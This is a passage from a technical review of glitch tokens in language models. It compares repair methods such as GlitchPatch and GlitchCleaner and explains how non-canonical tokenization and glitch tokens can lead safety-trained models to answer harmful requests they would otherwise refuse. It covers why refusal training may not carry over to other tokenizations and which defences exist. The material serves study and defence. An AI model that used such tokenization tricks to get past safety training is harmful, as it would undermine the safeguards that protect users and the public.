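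Unlike later repair, prevention also keeps unused entries from taking vocabulary places that common strings could have had, so text needs fewer tokens.

### Repairs inside the model

The simplest defence for a finished model is to remove or replace known glitch strings in the input. This changes the user's text, which may be unacceptable if the string is a product name or part of a program. Several research groups have therefore tried to change how the model processes glitch tokens.

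Zhang and colleagues extended GlitchProber, their detection program, with a repair that adjusts activations while the model is running. It works on the feed-forward blocks, which compute two sets of numbers from the same input, called the gate and the data, and multiply them entry by entry:

$$\text{output} = \bigl(\sigma(Z_1) \odot Z_2\bigr)\,W$$

Here σ(Z₁) is the gate, Z₂ is the data and *W* is a matrix that maps the result back to the original length. A gate value of zero sets the matching data value to zero.

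According to *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026), the program looks for neurons that are active for about 99 percent of normal tokens, or inactive for about 99 percent. When the prompt contains a glitch token, it moves these neurons closer to their usual values. For example, if a neuron is almost always inactive but has a value of 3 for " SolidGoldMagikarp", the program moves that value towards zero.

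GlitchProber repaired an average of 50 percent of the tokens that failed the repetition test in five models. The activation values it uses for the repair come from normal tokens in general, so they contain no information about how a particular glitch token is spelled. When the repair works, the model must already have had that information, and the abnormal activations must have kept the model from using it.

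The method has to monitor every request. In tests by Fan and colleagues, a simple implementation slowed Llama-2-7b-chat from 66 to 12 tokens per second. It also lowered Yi-6B-Chat's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 40.7 to 11.2, although the other four models' scores changed by less than 2 points.

GlitchEdit, which Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* as a way to reduce unsafe answers, changes the token's embedding once and involves no training. It mixes the embedding *e* with those of nearby normal tokens. If *k* neighbours count equally, the new embedding is

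$$e' = (1-\alpha)\,e + \alpha\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{n=1}^{k} e_n$$

With α = 0.5, mixing an embedding of (0.2, 0) with neighbours that average (1, 0.6) gives (0.6, 0.3). When Tang and colleagues later compared repair methods, they tried values of α from 0 to 1 and from one to ten neighbours. They kept a mixture only if the model then behaved correctly.

An edited model runs as fast as before. But the neighbours are embeddings of other strings, so the mixture may be a more typical input for the model without helping it identify the right string. With tied embeddings, the edit also changes the token's output embedding, which affects every prediction.

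Fan and colleagues' own method, GlitchCleaner, keeps the original weights and adds a small trained part that works only when the prompt contains a known glitch token. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply, which adds the product of two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, to a weight matrix *W*:

$$W' = W + \lambda\,\frac{s}{r}\,AB$$

The rank *r* is the width of the thin matrices and *s* is a scaling factor. Fan and colleagues set both to 4. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix *W* has 16.8 million entries, while *A* and *B* together have 32,768. The switch λ is 1 if any token in the prompt is on the list of glitch tokens and 0 otherwise.

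They attached these parts to the matrices that compute the gate and the data in layers near the output, where the activations of glitch and normal tokens differ most. They then trained the parts on requests to repeat each glitch token, paired with the correct answers.

GlitchCleaner repaired on average 86.9 percent of the glitch tokens in five models and between 93.7 and 98.4 percent in three newer ones. However, the training prompts used the same tokens and wording as the prompts that had identified the glitch tokens, and Fan and colleagues describe no separate test prompts. A high score may therefore only mean that the part added to the model memorized the answers to one kind of prompt.

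A different test supports this concern. Tang and colleagues found that GlitchCleaner fixed 68 percent of the glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 95 percent in the original paper. Their test also includes spelling and counting, which probably explains part of the difference.

Fan and colleagues call their repair lossless because the model is unchanged when the added part is off (λ = 0). But a single listed token switches that part on for the whole prompt, and their list for Llama-2-7b-chat has 4,743 tokens, or 15 percent of the vocabulary. Gemma-2b-it's GSM8K score fell from 11.0 to 9.3 after the repair, which suggests that the added part switches on for some ordinary questions. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same data did much more damage, reducing the score to 2.7.

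### Deleting merge rules

Companies often freeze a model after testing it thoroughly, and any change to its weights or internal calculations would mean testing it again. GlitchPatch, a method Tang and colleagues published as a preprint in October 2026, changes only the token sequence the model receives. In 2015, Sennrich and colleagues had already suggested undoing merges.

The obvious way to fix a glitch token is to delete the merge rule that creates it, so that the tokenizer produces its two parts instead. Tang and colleagues did this for all the glitch tokens of two models at once. It fixed 36.8 percent of them in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 40.7 percent in Qwen3.8-27B, but the total number of glitch tokens rose. The counts below are calculated from their percentages and rounded to the nearest ten.

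| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens before | 22,030 | 29,450 |
| Glitch tokens fixed | 8,110 | 12,000 |
| Normal tokens broken | 10,340 | 14,180 |
| Glitch tokens after | 24,250 | 31,640 |

Deleting the rules causes this damage because longer tokens need them. Qwen's tokenizer builds the normal token "Infrastructure" through the glitch token "rastructure". Without the rule for "rastructure", it splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model fails the test on that word. In the same way, deleting l + o from the toy tokenizer would split every "low" into single letters.

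Deleting more rules, so that the parts of a glitch token are also split, does not reliably help. Deleting one, two and three levels of rules fixed 36.8, 33.1 and 37.8 percent of glitch tokens in Llama and 40.7, 44.2 and 38.6 percent in Qwen. Each additional level also broke more normal tokens. The best way to split a token therefore varies, and the repair has to avoid breaking other words.

### How GlitchPatch chooses a replacement

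GlitchPatch keeps the tokenizer and all its merge rules. After the tokenizer encodes a text, a program looks up each token number in a table and replaces any listed glitch token with a stored sequence of normal tokens that decodes to exactly the same bytes. For example, it replaces the glitch token "rastructure" only where it appears as a separate token, so "Infrastructure" stays a single token.

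Most of the work goes into building the table once, before the model is used. For each glitch token, the program takes these steps.

1. It finds the ways to spell the token's bytes with normal tokens, meaning tokens that passed all three GlitchQuiz tasks. These need not be the parts from which BPE built the token. If the toy vocabulary also had a token "zk", "qzk" could become q·zk as well as qz·k.
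2. It estimates how promising each sequence is and keeps the best eight.
3. It tests these eight with the model and selects the most useful one.
4. It confirms the selected sequence with four new prompts and stores it only if the model passes all four.

The estimate in step 2 avoids running the full tests on every possible sequence. The program gives the model three short tests on each normal token and on each neighbouring pair, and records the share that the model fails, *f*. The score of a sequence *p* with tokens *v* is

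$$J(p) = \sum_{j} f(v_j) + 0.5\sum_{j\ge 2} f(v_{j-1},v_j) + 0.02\,\Delta(p)$$

where Δ is the number of added tokens. A lower score is better. If a sequence has two tokens and the model fails one of three tests on the second token and one of three on the pair, the score is 0.33 + 0.17 + 0.02 = 0.52.

In step 3, the model must pass one repetition, one spelling and one counting test with the new sequence. The program then calculates the sequence's utility from twelve more prompts, four for each skill:

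$$U(g,p) = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{m} - \kappa\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - \lambda\,\frac{\Delta(p)}{B}$$

The utility of replacing glitch token *g* with sequence *p* is the share of all prompts that the replacement repairs, minus a penalty for prompts it breaks and a small penalty for added length. There are *m* = 12 prompts, and the model passed *m*₊ of them with the original token. The replacement repairs *N*fix prompts and breaks *N*reg. It can add at most *B* = 8 tokens. The weights are κ = 2 and λ = 0.02.

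Suppose the model passed four of the twelve prompts with the original token. A replacement that repairs six prompts, breaks none and adds three tokens has a utility of 6/12 − 0 − 0.02 × 3/8, or about 0.49. One that repairs six, breaks one and adds one token has a utility of 6/12 − 2 × 1/4 − 0.02 × 1/8. The broken prompt cancels the six repairs, and the added token brings the utility just below zero. The program accepts a replacement only if its utility is above 0.05, so repairing one of the twelve prompts can be enough if none break.

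The formula divides by *m*₊, so it cannot handle a token that fails all twelve prompts. The program leaves these tokens unchanged, although they may be the worst cases. They made up only about 0.1 percent of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B. However, some of the prompts are multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, which the model can answer correctly by chance even if it learned nothing about the token.

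### Results

Tang and colleagues compared the four methods on ten models and measured downstream accuracy on five of them. The fix rate is the share of glitch tokens that pass all three GlitchQuiz tasks after repair. Downstream accuracy is the average score on the three realistic tasks mentioned earlier.

| Method | What it changes | Fix rate | Normal tokens broken, of about 1.6 million | Average hours to prepare | Downstream accuracy |
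|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | nothing | – | – | – | 45.2% |
| GlitchProber | activations | 24.6% | 382 | 2.2 | 46.8% |
| GlitchEdit | the token's embedding | 58.4% | 182 | 4.3 | 51.9% |
| GlitchCleaner | adds small matrices | 70.7% | 713 | 10.4 | 57.9% |
| GlitchPatch | the token sequence | 85.1% | 0 | 0.9 | 67.8% |

GlitchPatch had the highest fix rate on every model, from 80.5 to 91.0 percent, and reduced the average share of glitch tokens in the vocabulary from 14.9 to 2.3 percent. Tang and colleagues, who designed GlitchPatch, also ran the comparison and configured the competing methods. They plan to release their code when the paper is published, which would let others check these settings. GlitchProber's fix rate in this comparison was half of what Zhang and colleagues reported, though they tested other models and used only the repetition task.

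GlitchPatch broke no normal tokens because its table lists only glitch tokens, so a normal token tested on its own reaches the model unchanged and produces the same answer. The other methods broke at most about one normal token in 2,000.

A more informative test checks whether a replacement disturbs how a model handles the surrounding words. Tang and colleagues asked three models 1,500 questions about sentences that contained a repaired token, whose answers depended only on the other words. GlitchPatch corrected six wrong answers and made seven correct ones wrong.

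GlitchPatch was also tested on about 31,600 questions from standard benchmarks, counting each question once per model. It replaced a token in 489 of them, correcting five answers and making two correct answers wrong. It does little harm, but glitch tokens also seldom affect a model's score on such benchmarks.

The three downstream tasks are more relevant because every input contains a glitch token. After the repair, accuracy rose from 43.7 to 69.3 percent on questions about a named thing, from 39.5 to 65.7 percent on copying a sentence exactly, and from 52.6 to 68.3 percent on completing code that uses the string as a name. The models still failed on about a third of the inputs. In the first task, another language model judged only whether the answer was relevant to the named thing, so a relevant answer with a wrong detail could count as correct.

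GlitchPatch could not repair 12.5 percent of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B. For 5 percent of them, mostly single bytes and other short pieces, no suitable sequence of normal tokens exists. For another 5.6 percent, the gain was too small to meet the threshold. Most of the rest got a replacement that failed the final test.

The method also repairs only what the model reads, so a model that can't write a particular token still can't write it afterwards.

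### Whether the repaired tokens were undertrained

Finer splitting should make almost any string easier to spell and count, so a high fix rate does not show that undertraining caused the original failures. GlitchPatch searches for a split that gives correct answers, so it would also find one for a well-trained token whose letters the model can't count.

The results for different kinds of failure support this explanation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GlitchPatch fixed 81.8 percent of the tokens that failed the repetition task and, by subtraction from the published counts, about 90 percent of those that failed only the length task. It therefore worked best on the tokens whose failures are least likely to be caused by undertraining.

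Finer splitting can't explain the whole gain, though. Tang and colleagues also replaced each glitch token with its single characters or bytes, without limiting the length. This fixed 48 to 54 percent of the tokens in three models, while GlitchPatch fixed 85 to 89 percent. Deleting merge rules also broke many normal tokens, so a finer split can make a string harder for a model to handle.

The way the tokens were selected may inflate every fix rate in the table. A token counted as a glitch token if it failed at least one of three prompts, and small changes to a prompt can change a model's answer. Some tokens that failed narrowly would probably pass after any change to the input, and some normal tokens would fail. Testing the original tokens with reworded prompts and no repair would show how often this happens. This problem affects GlitchPatch less than the other methods because each replacement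 has to pass several differently worded tests before it is used.

The best evidence that the repair helps with more than spelling is that it also improves the models' predictions of ordinary text. For each model, Tang and colleagues used 1,000 passages that each contained a glitch token and measured the prediction error on the next 32 tokens, which are the same with and without the repair. GlitchPatch reduced the error by 3.8 percent on average, while the other methods reduced it by 0.5 to 2.2 percent.

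Predicting these tokens does not require the model to spell or count. Splitting ordinary text in unusual ways generally makes models perform worse, so an improvement from splitting glitch tokens suggests that those tokens gave the models less information than their parts did. One could confirm this by splitting normal tokens in the same passages and checking whether the error rises.

None of these tests measured how often the repaired tokens occurred in training, and OLMo, whose token counts are public, was not among the ten models.

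The table works only for the model and tokenizer it was built for. After further fine-tuning, a replacement that worked before may fail, and a token that used to cause trouble may no longer need replacing. Developers would have to build a new table for every new version, which took 0.4 to 2.1 hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors for the models in the study. They can do this before release. Using the table then slows the model by less than 0.1 percent on average if one request in ten contains a listed token.

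## Why safety training may not cover other tokenizations

Repairs like GlitchPatch rely on models understanding a string split into tokens they would not normally receive. But a model can understand a request split this way and still not respond as post-training taught it to. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, found that safety-trained models answered some harmful requests when the text was tokenized non-canonically, but refused the same text in its canonical tokenization.

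This shows that such tokenizations exist, but a typical non-canonical tokenization may have a much smaller effect. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) gives an idea of the average effect. It tested BPE-dropout, which randomly skips token merges, as a defence against attacks that add a specially built string to a harmful request. Such strings probably depend on exact token combinations, so breaking up the tokens should stop them from working. The defence helped to some extent, but it also changed how models handled harmful requests without an added string. With 40 percent of merges skipped, two of three models answered slightly more of these requests and the third slightly fewer. No change was larger than about 5 percentage points.

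The paper concludes that instruction-tuned models may be good at refusing properly tokenized requests but worse at refusing those tokenized in other ways. The evidence is thin because the changes were small and went in both directions.

### Why understanding carries over

Pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, uses canonical tokenization just as post-training does, so the model doesn't see the same text split in several ways. It learns about other tokenizations indirectly, because web text contains typos, line breaks in the middle of words and unusual compounds, which make the tokenizer split familiar words into unfamiliar pieces. *Baseline Defenses* gives this as the likely reason that retokenizing harmless text has little effect on what a model writes.

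Safety training uses far less text than pretraining, so it probably contains far fewer words broken up by accident. If one in a thousand of the 402 billion tokens in GPT-J's pretraining came from such words, the model would have seen about 400 million such tokens. A set of 30,000 safety examples with 200 tokens each would contain 6 million tokens and, at the same rate, only 6,000 from broken-up words. Few of those would come from the words that make a request harmful.

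Geh and colleagues tested how well models understand text under non-canonical tokenization, using 15 harmless questions with four possible answers each. They defined a tokenization's distance from the canonical one as the number of token insertions needed to get from one to the other, and sampled 128 tokenizations at each distance. The accuracy of three models fell smoothly as the distance grew. Fifteen questions is a very small sample, but the result agrees with the much larger benchmark tests by Zheng and colleagues.

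### Why refusal may not

According to Geh and colleagues, safety training moves probability from answers to harmful requests towards refusals, but mainly for the canonical tokenization. Pretraining uses enough data for a model to learn what a text means under many tokenizations. Post-training uses comparatively little data, perhaps too little for the model to learn to refuse under those tokenizations too. They proposed this explanation but did not test it by varying the amount of safety training.

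*Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026) provides some evidence that safety training may not cover other tokenizations. Li, Wu and Liu studied harmful requests altered so that the tokenizer splits important words. This differs from non-canonical tokenization because the altered text is still tokenized canonically, but in both cases the model receives a familiar word in unfamiliar pieces. They searched 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets and found no deliberately broken-up prompts. AI companies' own training data may differ, and the search could have missed lightly altered text.

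They also compared base and post-trained versions of three models, measuring how strongly each favoured starting a reply with a refusal rather than an agreement. This preference was 3.5 to 9 times as large in the post-trained versions. Refusal therefore comes mostly from post-training, while the ability to understand the request comes from pretraining, as the explanation requires.

Zheng and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which is also part of post-training, enables models to fluently answer prompts with non-canonical tokenization. One could object that it is unclear why a small amount of post-training would be enough for fluent answers but not for refusals.

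A model can learn to reply fluently to any message, but a refusal depends on the model recognizing something in the request. If an unusual tokenization weakens that recognition, the model's general tendency to answer remains.

Losing only part of the effect of safety training can change whether a model refuses. As a toy example, suppose a model tuned only to be helpful gives the first word of an answer a logit 2 points higher than the first word of a refusal. Safety training adds 5 points to the refusal when the request looks harmful, so the refusal leads by 3. If these are the only two options, the model refuses with a probability of 95 percent. The table shows what happens if the same request, split into different tokens, triggers only some of those 5 points.

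| Points added to the refusal | Lead of the refusal | Probability of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 95% |
| 3 | 1 | 73% |
| 1 | −1 | 27% |

The model may still know as much about the subject of the request in the last row as in the first.

Zheng and colleagues did not measure refusals, so their results are compatible with this account but don't confirm it. The contrast also looks less sharp in the average results of *Baseline Defenses*, where skipping 40 percent of merges made ordinary answers worse too. The share of answers that a judge preferred to a reference model's fell from 54 to 48 percent for one model and from 53 to 49 percent for another. A direct test would give one model harmless and harmful requests at the same distances from the canonical tokenization and compare how quickly its accuracy and its refusals decline.

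Ghosh and Jyothi point out that researchers have so far demonstrated the refusal gap only in English. Since robustness to recutting varies so much between languages, the gap may be larger or smaller in others.

### Who can send a non-canonical sequence

A service that accepts only text always gives its model the canonical sequence. Geh and colleagues therefore consider closed models inherently protected from this problem if they don't accept token IDs. Their method also needs the model's output probabilities, which many companies don't reveal.

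The protection is a problem for customers who need to work with tokens directly, for example when fine-tuning a model. It also doesn't help with open models, since anyone who runs one controls its input.

A service that does accept token numbers can decode them to text and encode the text again, so that the model always receives the canonical sequence. In the toy vocabulary, l·o·w decodes to "low", which the tokenizer then encodes as the single token low.

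Geh and colleagues say that this solves the problem completely only if the tokenizer is one-to-one, so that converting tokens to text loses no information. Most tokenizers aren't. Gemma 2, for example, has two tokens for the letter "q". Geh and colleagues counted 8,381 pairs of tokens that decode to the same string in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3.

These counts make the problem look worse than it is. A group of *k* tokens with the same string contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so fewer than 800 tokens could account for all the pairs in Llama 3. Many of these tokens may share a string because each holds part of a character, and programs usually display any incomplete character as the same replacement symbol. In a full prompt, neighbouring tokens often supply the missing bytes.

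Losing this information also doesn't seem to bring back the refusal gap. If a user sends the less common "q" token, re-encoding replaces it with the usual one, which is the purpose of the defence. The loss matters when the difference was intentional, for instance if a special token and ordinary text decode to the same characters, so developers would have to handle special tokens separately.

Re-encoding also undoes deliberate changes to tokenization that improve answers, such as grouping the digits of a number from the right. A service that uses GlitchPatch would have to re-encode before applying the repair, because re-encoding afterwards would restore the glitch tokens.

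The defence can't help if the text itself is altered, because re-encoding leaves a misspelled request unchanged.

### Changing the training

Training could address both altered text and text split into different tokens. *Baseline Defenses* suggests using BPE-dropout during fine-tuning so that the model learns to refuse the same request in many tokenizations, but the paper did not try this.

Li, Wu and Liu fine-tuned models on harmful requests in broken-up form, paired with refusals. This largely closed the gap in three of five model families, but those three models had learned to refuse more often in general, and their refusal rates on harmless requests rose by 19 to 61 percentage points. Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, did not reliably close the gap in any tested configuration.

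The failure may come from the training method, since they trained only small added matrices and left the original weights unchanged. But the result shows that adding the missing examples to post-training is not enough by itself. Ghosh and Jyothi's experiment with varied tokenizations, described earlier, supports this, because it raised scores in every tokenization without narrowing the difference between them.

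Geh and colleagues argue that fully solving the problem may require making safety part of pretraining, so that a model learns to refuse at the same scale as it learns what words mean. Refusals would then be more likely to carry over to unusual tokenizations, as its understanding of words does.

None of these studies tested the proposal. Pretraining on refusals would still show the model only canonical sequences, so it would depend on the same accidental variety from typos and broken words. It would also be expensive to try, because developers would have to train a new model from scratch, though a small one would be enough for a first test. Researchers could train one copy with safety examples mixed into pretraining and another with the same examples added afterwards, then compare their refusals of requests tokenized in non-canonical ways.

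### Glitch tokens and unsafe answers

Glitch tokens are a related concern, and re-encoding does not protect against them. Most appear in the canonical tokenization of some string, so a user can send one to a model by typing that string.

Tang and colleagues tested three open models before and after repair with GlitchPatch. They gave each model 1,000 harmful requests, each containing a randomly chosen glitch token. Another language model judged the answers and agreed with two human reviewers on 93 of 100. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4 percent of the requests before repair and 6.1 percent after.

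The 23.4 percent can't be attributed to the glitch tokens, because Tang and colleagues did not report results for the same requests without them. Safety-trained models answer some harmful requests regardless of wording, and an odd string in a request might confuse a model even if its tokens are well trained.

The drop is better evidence because the text of each request stayed the same and only its tokens changed. Across the 3,000 requests, unsafe answers fell from 703 to 182, too large a drop to be chance. Some of the remaining cases probably involve tokens that GlitchPatch couldn't repair. If requests with those tokens had kept their old rate of unsafe answers, they would account for about half of the 182.

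The result is also relevant to the refusal gap, because GlitchPatch gives the model a non-canonical sequence. Retokenizing made refusals more frequent here. GlitchPatch retokenizes only the glitch token, so the rest of the request keeps its usual tokenization.

The other repair methods hint at how glitch tokens might interfere with refusals. The fix rates below are averages for the same three models.

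| Method | Glitch tokens fixed | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 23.4% |
| GlitchProber | 26% | 21.2% |
| GlitchEdit | 60% | 8.8% |
| GlitchCleaner | 73% | 15.6% |
| GlitchPatch | 87% | 6.1% |

GlitchEdit makes a token's embedding more typical, while GlitchCleaner trains the model to repeat the token's string. GlitchEdit fixed fewer tokens but prevented more unsafe answers. This suggests that a token's unusual embedding disrupts refusals more than the model's failure to read the token does. But the evidence covers only two methods, and Tang and colleagues designed GlitchEdit specifically to reduce unsafe answers.

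Their earlier paper, *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, reported a much larger effect, with GlitchEdit lowering the average share of unsafe answers from 96.36 to 2.87 percent. The starting rates in the two papers, 96 and 23 percent, are too far apart for either to serve as a general estimate of the danger. The earlier tests were designed to exploit glitch tokens, while the later ones used randomly chosen tokens, and the models also differed. Tang and colleagues reported their earlier findings to nine affected companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

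Two more runs would show how much the glitch tokens contribute to the 23.4 percent rate of unsafe answers. One would use the same requests without the added strings, and the other would replace each glitch token with an ordinary word of similar length. If the models gave unsafe answers to about 6 percent of the requests in both runs, most of the original rate would be due to the glitch tokens.

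## What happens to the findings when the tokenizer changes

GPT-4 has no trouble with " SolidGoldMagikarp", the string that ChatGPT turned into "distribute" in early 2023. *SmartyHeaderCode*, a forum post about anomalous tokens in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, explains that the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3 has a single token for the whole string, while GPT-4's tokenizer splits it into " Solid", "Gold", "Mag", "ik" and "arp". These five pieces are common, so the model has learned them well. Almost all the other strings that caused glitches in GPT-2 and GPT-3 became harmless in the same way.

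A glitch token is an entry in one particular vocabulary, and the string itself is not the problem. If the developers rebuilt the toy tokenizer from text without "qzk", it would split that string into q, z and k, which a model would know from other words.

Findings about a model remain true of that model when later models use a different tokenizer. GPT-J still has the GPT-2 vocabulary, so anyone who runs it today can reproduce its failures. But a change of tokenizer removes the reason to expect the same strings to cause failures in the next model.

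### New vocabularies, new strings

The table lists what happened to known strings in five cases where developers replaced, extended or kept a vocabulary.

| Change | Vocabulary | Old strings | New trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | replaced | almost all harmless, but " davidjl" still failed | " ForCanBeConverted" |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | replaced | harmless | Chinese lottery phrases |
| Claude 2.1 to Claude 3 | apparently replaced | no candidate worked | unknown |
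| GPT-4 to Llama 3 | extended by 28,000 tokens | " ForCanBeConverted" still undertrained | "krvldkf" |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | kept | some lottery phrases still failed | unknown |

The evidence for GPT-4 and GPT-4o comes from Land and Bartolo. Several open models use GPT-4's tokenizer, cl100k, or an extended version of it. Land and Bartolo took strings these models failed on, including " ForCanBeConverted", "$PostalCodesNL" and "useRalative", and tried them on OpenAI's models.

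Their test hid the strings in Python code as a list of passwords. They asked the model to put each password on its own line and never to change a value, however strange, because a change would break the application. They sometimes added a label before a string, because models often drop a space after a quotation mark even when the token is normal, and that would have looked like a failure.

All OpenAI models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of the strings. Some wrote a different string and then failed to distinguish it from the original. Others began repeating text.

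GPT-4o has a new tokenizer with a larger vocabulary, in which Land and Bartolo found new problem tokens. One is a single character that appears to make the model write its end-of-text marker. Others, such as " 天天中彩票APP" (roughly "win the lottery every day app"), seem to come from Chinese advertisements.

The larger vocabulary probably made such tokens more likely. *Problematic Tokens* (2024) gives an example of a Chinese text that takes 12 tokens in GPT-4 and only 2 in GPT-4o. Fewer tokens make the model cheaper to run, but a tokenizer can only encode that text in two tokens if its vocabulary contains whole phrases. A phrase is rarer than its characters and appears in fewer settings, so it is more likely to be missing from the training data. A vocabulary with only short Chinese tokens would split a lottery slogan into ordinary characters that are common in the training data.

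Land and Bartolo had Claude 2's tokenizer but no open model that used it. Anthropic's software development kit included the tokenizer, with a note that it was not accurate for Claude 3. Land and Bartolo searched its vocabulary for long tokens contained in even longer ones and found candidates such as "CandidateFaciNum", which is part of "iCandidateFaciNum", and "BFrontend", which is part of "DVBFrontend".

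Some of the candidates caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none seemed to affect the Claude 3 models. A new tokenizer would produce this result. But the test used only candidates from the old vocabulary, so it could not reveal any glitch tokens specific to Claude 3.

Anthropic announced an updated tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 and said that the same input could produce roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. Willison (2026) checked this with Anthropic's token-counting service. Opus 4.7's system prompt came to 7,335 tokens, 1.46 times the count for Opus 4.6, while a 30-page PDF produced only 1.08 times as many.

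When a tokenizer splits the same text into more tokens, the tokens are shorter on average, and short tokens tend to occur more often in training. Opus 4.7 may still have as many undertrained tokens as its predecessor, because counting tokens in ordinary text doesn't reveal vocabulary entries that ordinary text never uses. Anyone with a list of glitch tokens for an earlier Claude model would have to test it again on Opus 4.7.

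### Inherited vocabularies

When developers keep an old vocabulary, its problem tokens can reappear in models with entirely different weights. Land and Bartolo tested two of Mistral's closed models and found that they failed on different strings, and that each model's failures matched a different tokenizer. The "medium" model, which a leaked early version suggested was derived from Llama 2 70B, failed to repeat strings that are typically undertrained in Llama 2. The "large" model failed on strings typical of Mistral's own small open models.

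The "large" model also sometimes answered with special tokens, including a marker for tool calls. Mistral later published a tokenizer containing these tokens alongside its 8x22B model.

Extending a vocabulary keeps its existing problems and usually adds new ones. Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen both extend OpenAI's cl100k vocabulary. The token " ForCanBeConverted", which caused trouble in OpenAI's models, is also a confirmed undertrained token in Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 72B Chat. Qwen's added tokens include archaic Chinese characters, as well as valid Korean characters that never appear in normal text.

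The Japanese company Rakuten extended Mistral's vocabulary in the same way and trained the model further. The extended vocabulary includes the undertrained fragment "稲田大学", the name of Waseda University without its first character.

OpenAI kept GPT-4o's tokenizer for GPT-5, and some of the problems carried over. In the translation test with tokens from gpt-oss, GPT-5 never correctly translated "天天中彩票能", which is similar to the lottery string that Land and Bartolo found in GPT-4o, but it always translated some of the other spam tokens correctly. The tests on the two models used different strings and prompts, so they don't show how much of GPT-4o's list still applies to GPT-5.

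GPT-6 probably has the same tokenizer, although OpenAI has not confirmed this. Willison cites an experiment in which the developer William Liu counted the tokens in 31 test texts with seven models from the GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 families. All seven gave the same count for every text, a total of 44,794 tokens per model.

Two unrelated tokenizers would almost never produce the same token counts for all 31 texts. But the experiment could miss a small change to rare entries. If OpenAI had removed only the lottery phrases, the counts would still match unless one of the texts contained such a phrase.

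Token counts could show whether a phrase is a single vocabulary entry, even in a closed model with no published tokenizer. Suppose the service counts 10 tokens for a short sentence and 11 after a researcher inserts a six-character lottery phrase. If the words around the phrase still split as before, the phrase must be a single entry. The count shows only that the entry exists, so the researcher would still have to ask the model to repeat or translate the phrase to test how it handles it.

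Tang and colleagues write that glitch tokens persist in GPT-6 and cite a user's report of ChatGPT repeating itself endlessly. Land and Bartolo saw the same failure in older OpenAI models, but it can have causes other than glitch tokens. A shared tokenizer makes glitch tokens in GPT-6 plausible, but a test with particular tokens would be much better evidence.

### The same tokenizer in a new checkpoint

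Two checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights) can share a tokenizer and still have different glitch tokens. For example, Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as undertrained in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, whose vocabulary it comes from.

The counts for models with the same vocabulary show how much two lists can differ. If one list has *a* tokens and a shorter one has *b*, at least *a* − *b* tokens on the longer list are missing from the shorter one.

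| Models | Confirmed undertrained tokens | Minimum share of the longer list missing from the shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B and 7B | 3,161 and 800 | 75% |
| Command R and R+ | 306 and 75 | 75% |
| Llama 2 7B and 70B | 20 and 32 | 38% |
| GPT-2 Medium and XL | 49 and 67 | 27% |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | 556 and 462 | 17% |

The true differences could be larger, since two lists of equal length might have no tokens in common. The lists do overlap, though. Both Llama 2 models fail on " Mediabestanden" and " Portály", and both Command R models fail on "AddLanguageSpecificText". But Land and Bartolo chose their published examples partly for similarity across models, so the examples probably make the lists look more alike than they are.

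The larger model has the shorter list in three of the five pairs and the longer list in the other two, so size alone does not explain the differences. Models in one family may also differ in how much text they trained on and for how long.

Lists from broader tests also change. Using three tasks, repeating, spelling and counting, Tang and colleagues found 31,040 glitch tokens in Qwen3.6-27B and 29,451 in Qwen3.8-27B, which both have 248,320 vocabulary entries. At least 1,589 of the older model's glitch tokens, or 5 percent, therefore passed in the newer one. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has a vocabulary of the same size, had 35,261.

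Some of these changes probably come from tokens that narrowly pass or fail the test. Tang and colleagues always took the model's most probable answer, so repeating the test on the same checkpoint should give the same result. A slightly different checkpoint may reverse the order of two nearly equally probable answers, which moves the token from one list to the other. For the same reason, a GlitchPatch table needs rebuilding after every fine-tuning.

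### What each finding depends on

A finding holds only while the conditions that produced it remain in place. The table sorts the main findings by those conditions, from most specific to most general.

| Finding | Depends on | Can fail when |
|---|---|---|
| A list of glitch tokens | one vocabulary and usually one checkpoint | the tokenizer or the weights change |
| Undertrained tokens have short input embeddings | untied embeddings, and weight decay or short starting values | the training recipe changes |
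| Undertrained tokens point in the same direction | output embeddings and some known untrained tokens | no reliable reference tokens exist |
| Merging leaves unused fragments | byte-pair encoding | the tokenizer uses another method |
| Some vocabulary entries are undertrained | a vocabulary built separately from the model | the vocabulary matches the training text, or there is none |
| A model understands an input but responds badly to it | post-training that covers less than pretraining | post-training covers the input |

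A detection formula can fail even if the tokenizer stays the same. Ranking tokens by the length of their input embeddings failed on the first version of OLMo but worked on version 1.7, because the developers had started to apply weight decay to the embeddings. Someone who applies the formula to a new model should therefore first check how its developers trained it, or test the formula on tokens whose status is known.

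Formulas that need only the tokenizer are easier to carry over. For example, comparing the numbers of a fragment and its longer token works for any byte-pair vocabulary whose tokens are numbered in merge order. But *A new class of glitch tokens*, which describes this method, expresses doubt that it will find many real glitch tokens in later GPT models, because they were probably trained on enough examples of even rare fragments. The gap in numbers may remain in those models even if the tokens no longer cause bad behaviour.

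Land and Bartolo also limit their conclusions to byte-pair encoding. They expect that results may differ significantly for models with Unigram tokenizers, the main alternative, but they did not test any. Unigram does not build tokens by merging, so it leaves no intermediate fragments, and developers can use it to vary how text is split during training. A Unigram vocabulary could still contain a username that is missing from the model's training text, because that problem does not depend on merging.

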